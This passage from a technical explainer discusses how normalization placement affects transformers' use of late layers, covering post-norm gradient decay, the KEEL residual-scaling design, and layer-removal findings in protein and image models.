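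The grown models show that training can make late layers more useful without moving the normalization, so pre-norm can't be the whole explanation. They also performed better on mathematics with almost the same loss, which suggests that average loss can fail to reflect the benefits of using depth differently. But the scores don't simply follow the use of late layers, because LayerNorm Scaling also improved scores on the simple reasoning tasks.

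Other evidence suggests that normalization still limits what deep models can achieve. Post-norm models are hard to train because the gradient, the signal that tells each layer how to change, shrinks on its way back through the network. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, estimate that it falls by a factor of about √2 at each attention or MLP part. After 64 parts, less than a billionth of it would remain. Their design, KEEL, prevents this by multiplying the stream by the total number of parts, L, before each addition:

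h_next = Norm(L · h + F(Norm(h)))

By the same estimate, more than 99% of the gradient would remain with 64 parts. KEEL trained stably with more than 1,000 parts and outperformed pre-norm models at every depth tested from 64 to 1,024 parts. This improvement shows that very deep models can make better use of additional layers. But multiplying the stream by L also makes each new contribution relatively small, at least at the start of training, so those layers may still refine or average instead of composing.

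The architecture and training data may matter too. In most of the protein models that Siji and colleagues tested, late layers had less effect on later computation as the models grew. This trend did not strengthen in ProGen3, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. DeiT-Base tolerates more block removals than ViT-Base even though the two image networks have the same architecture, so the position of normalization can't explain the difference.
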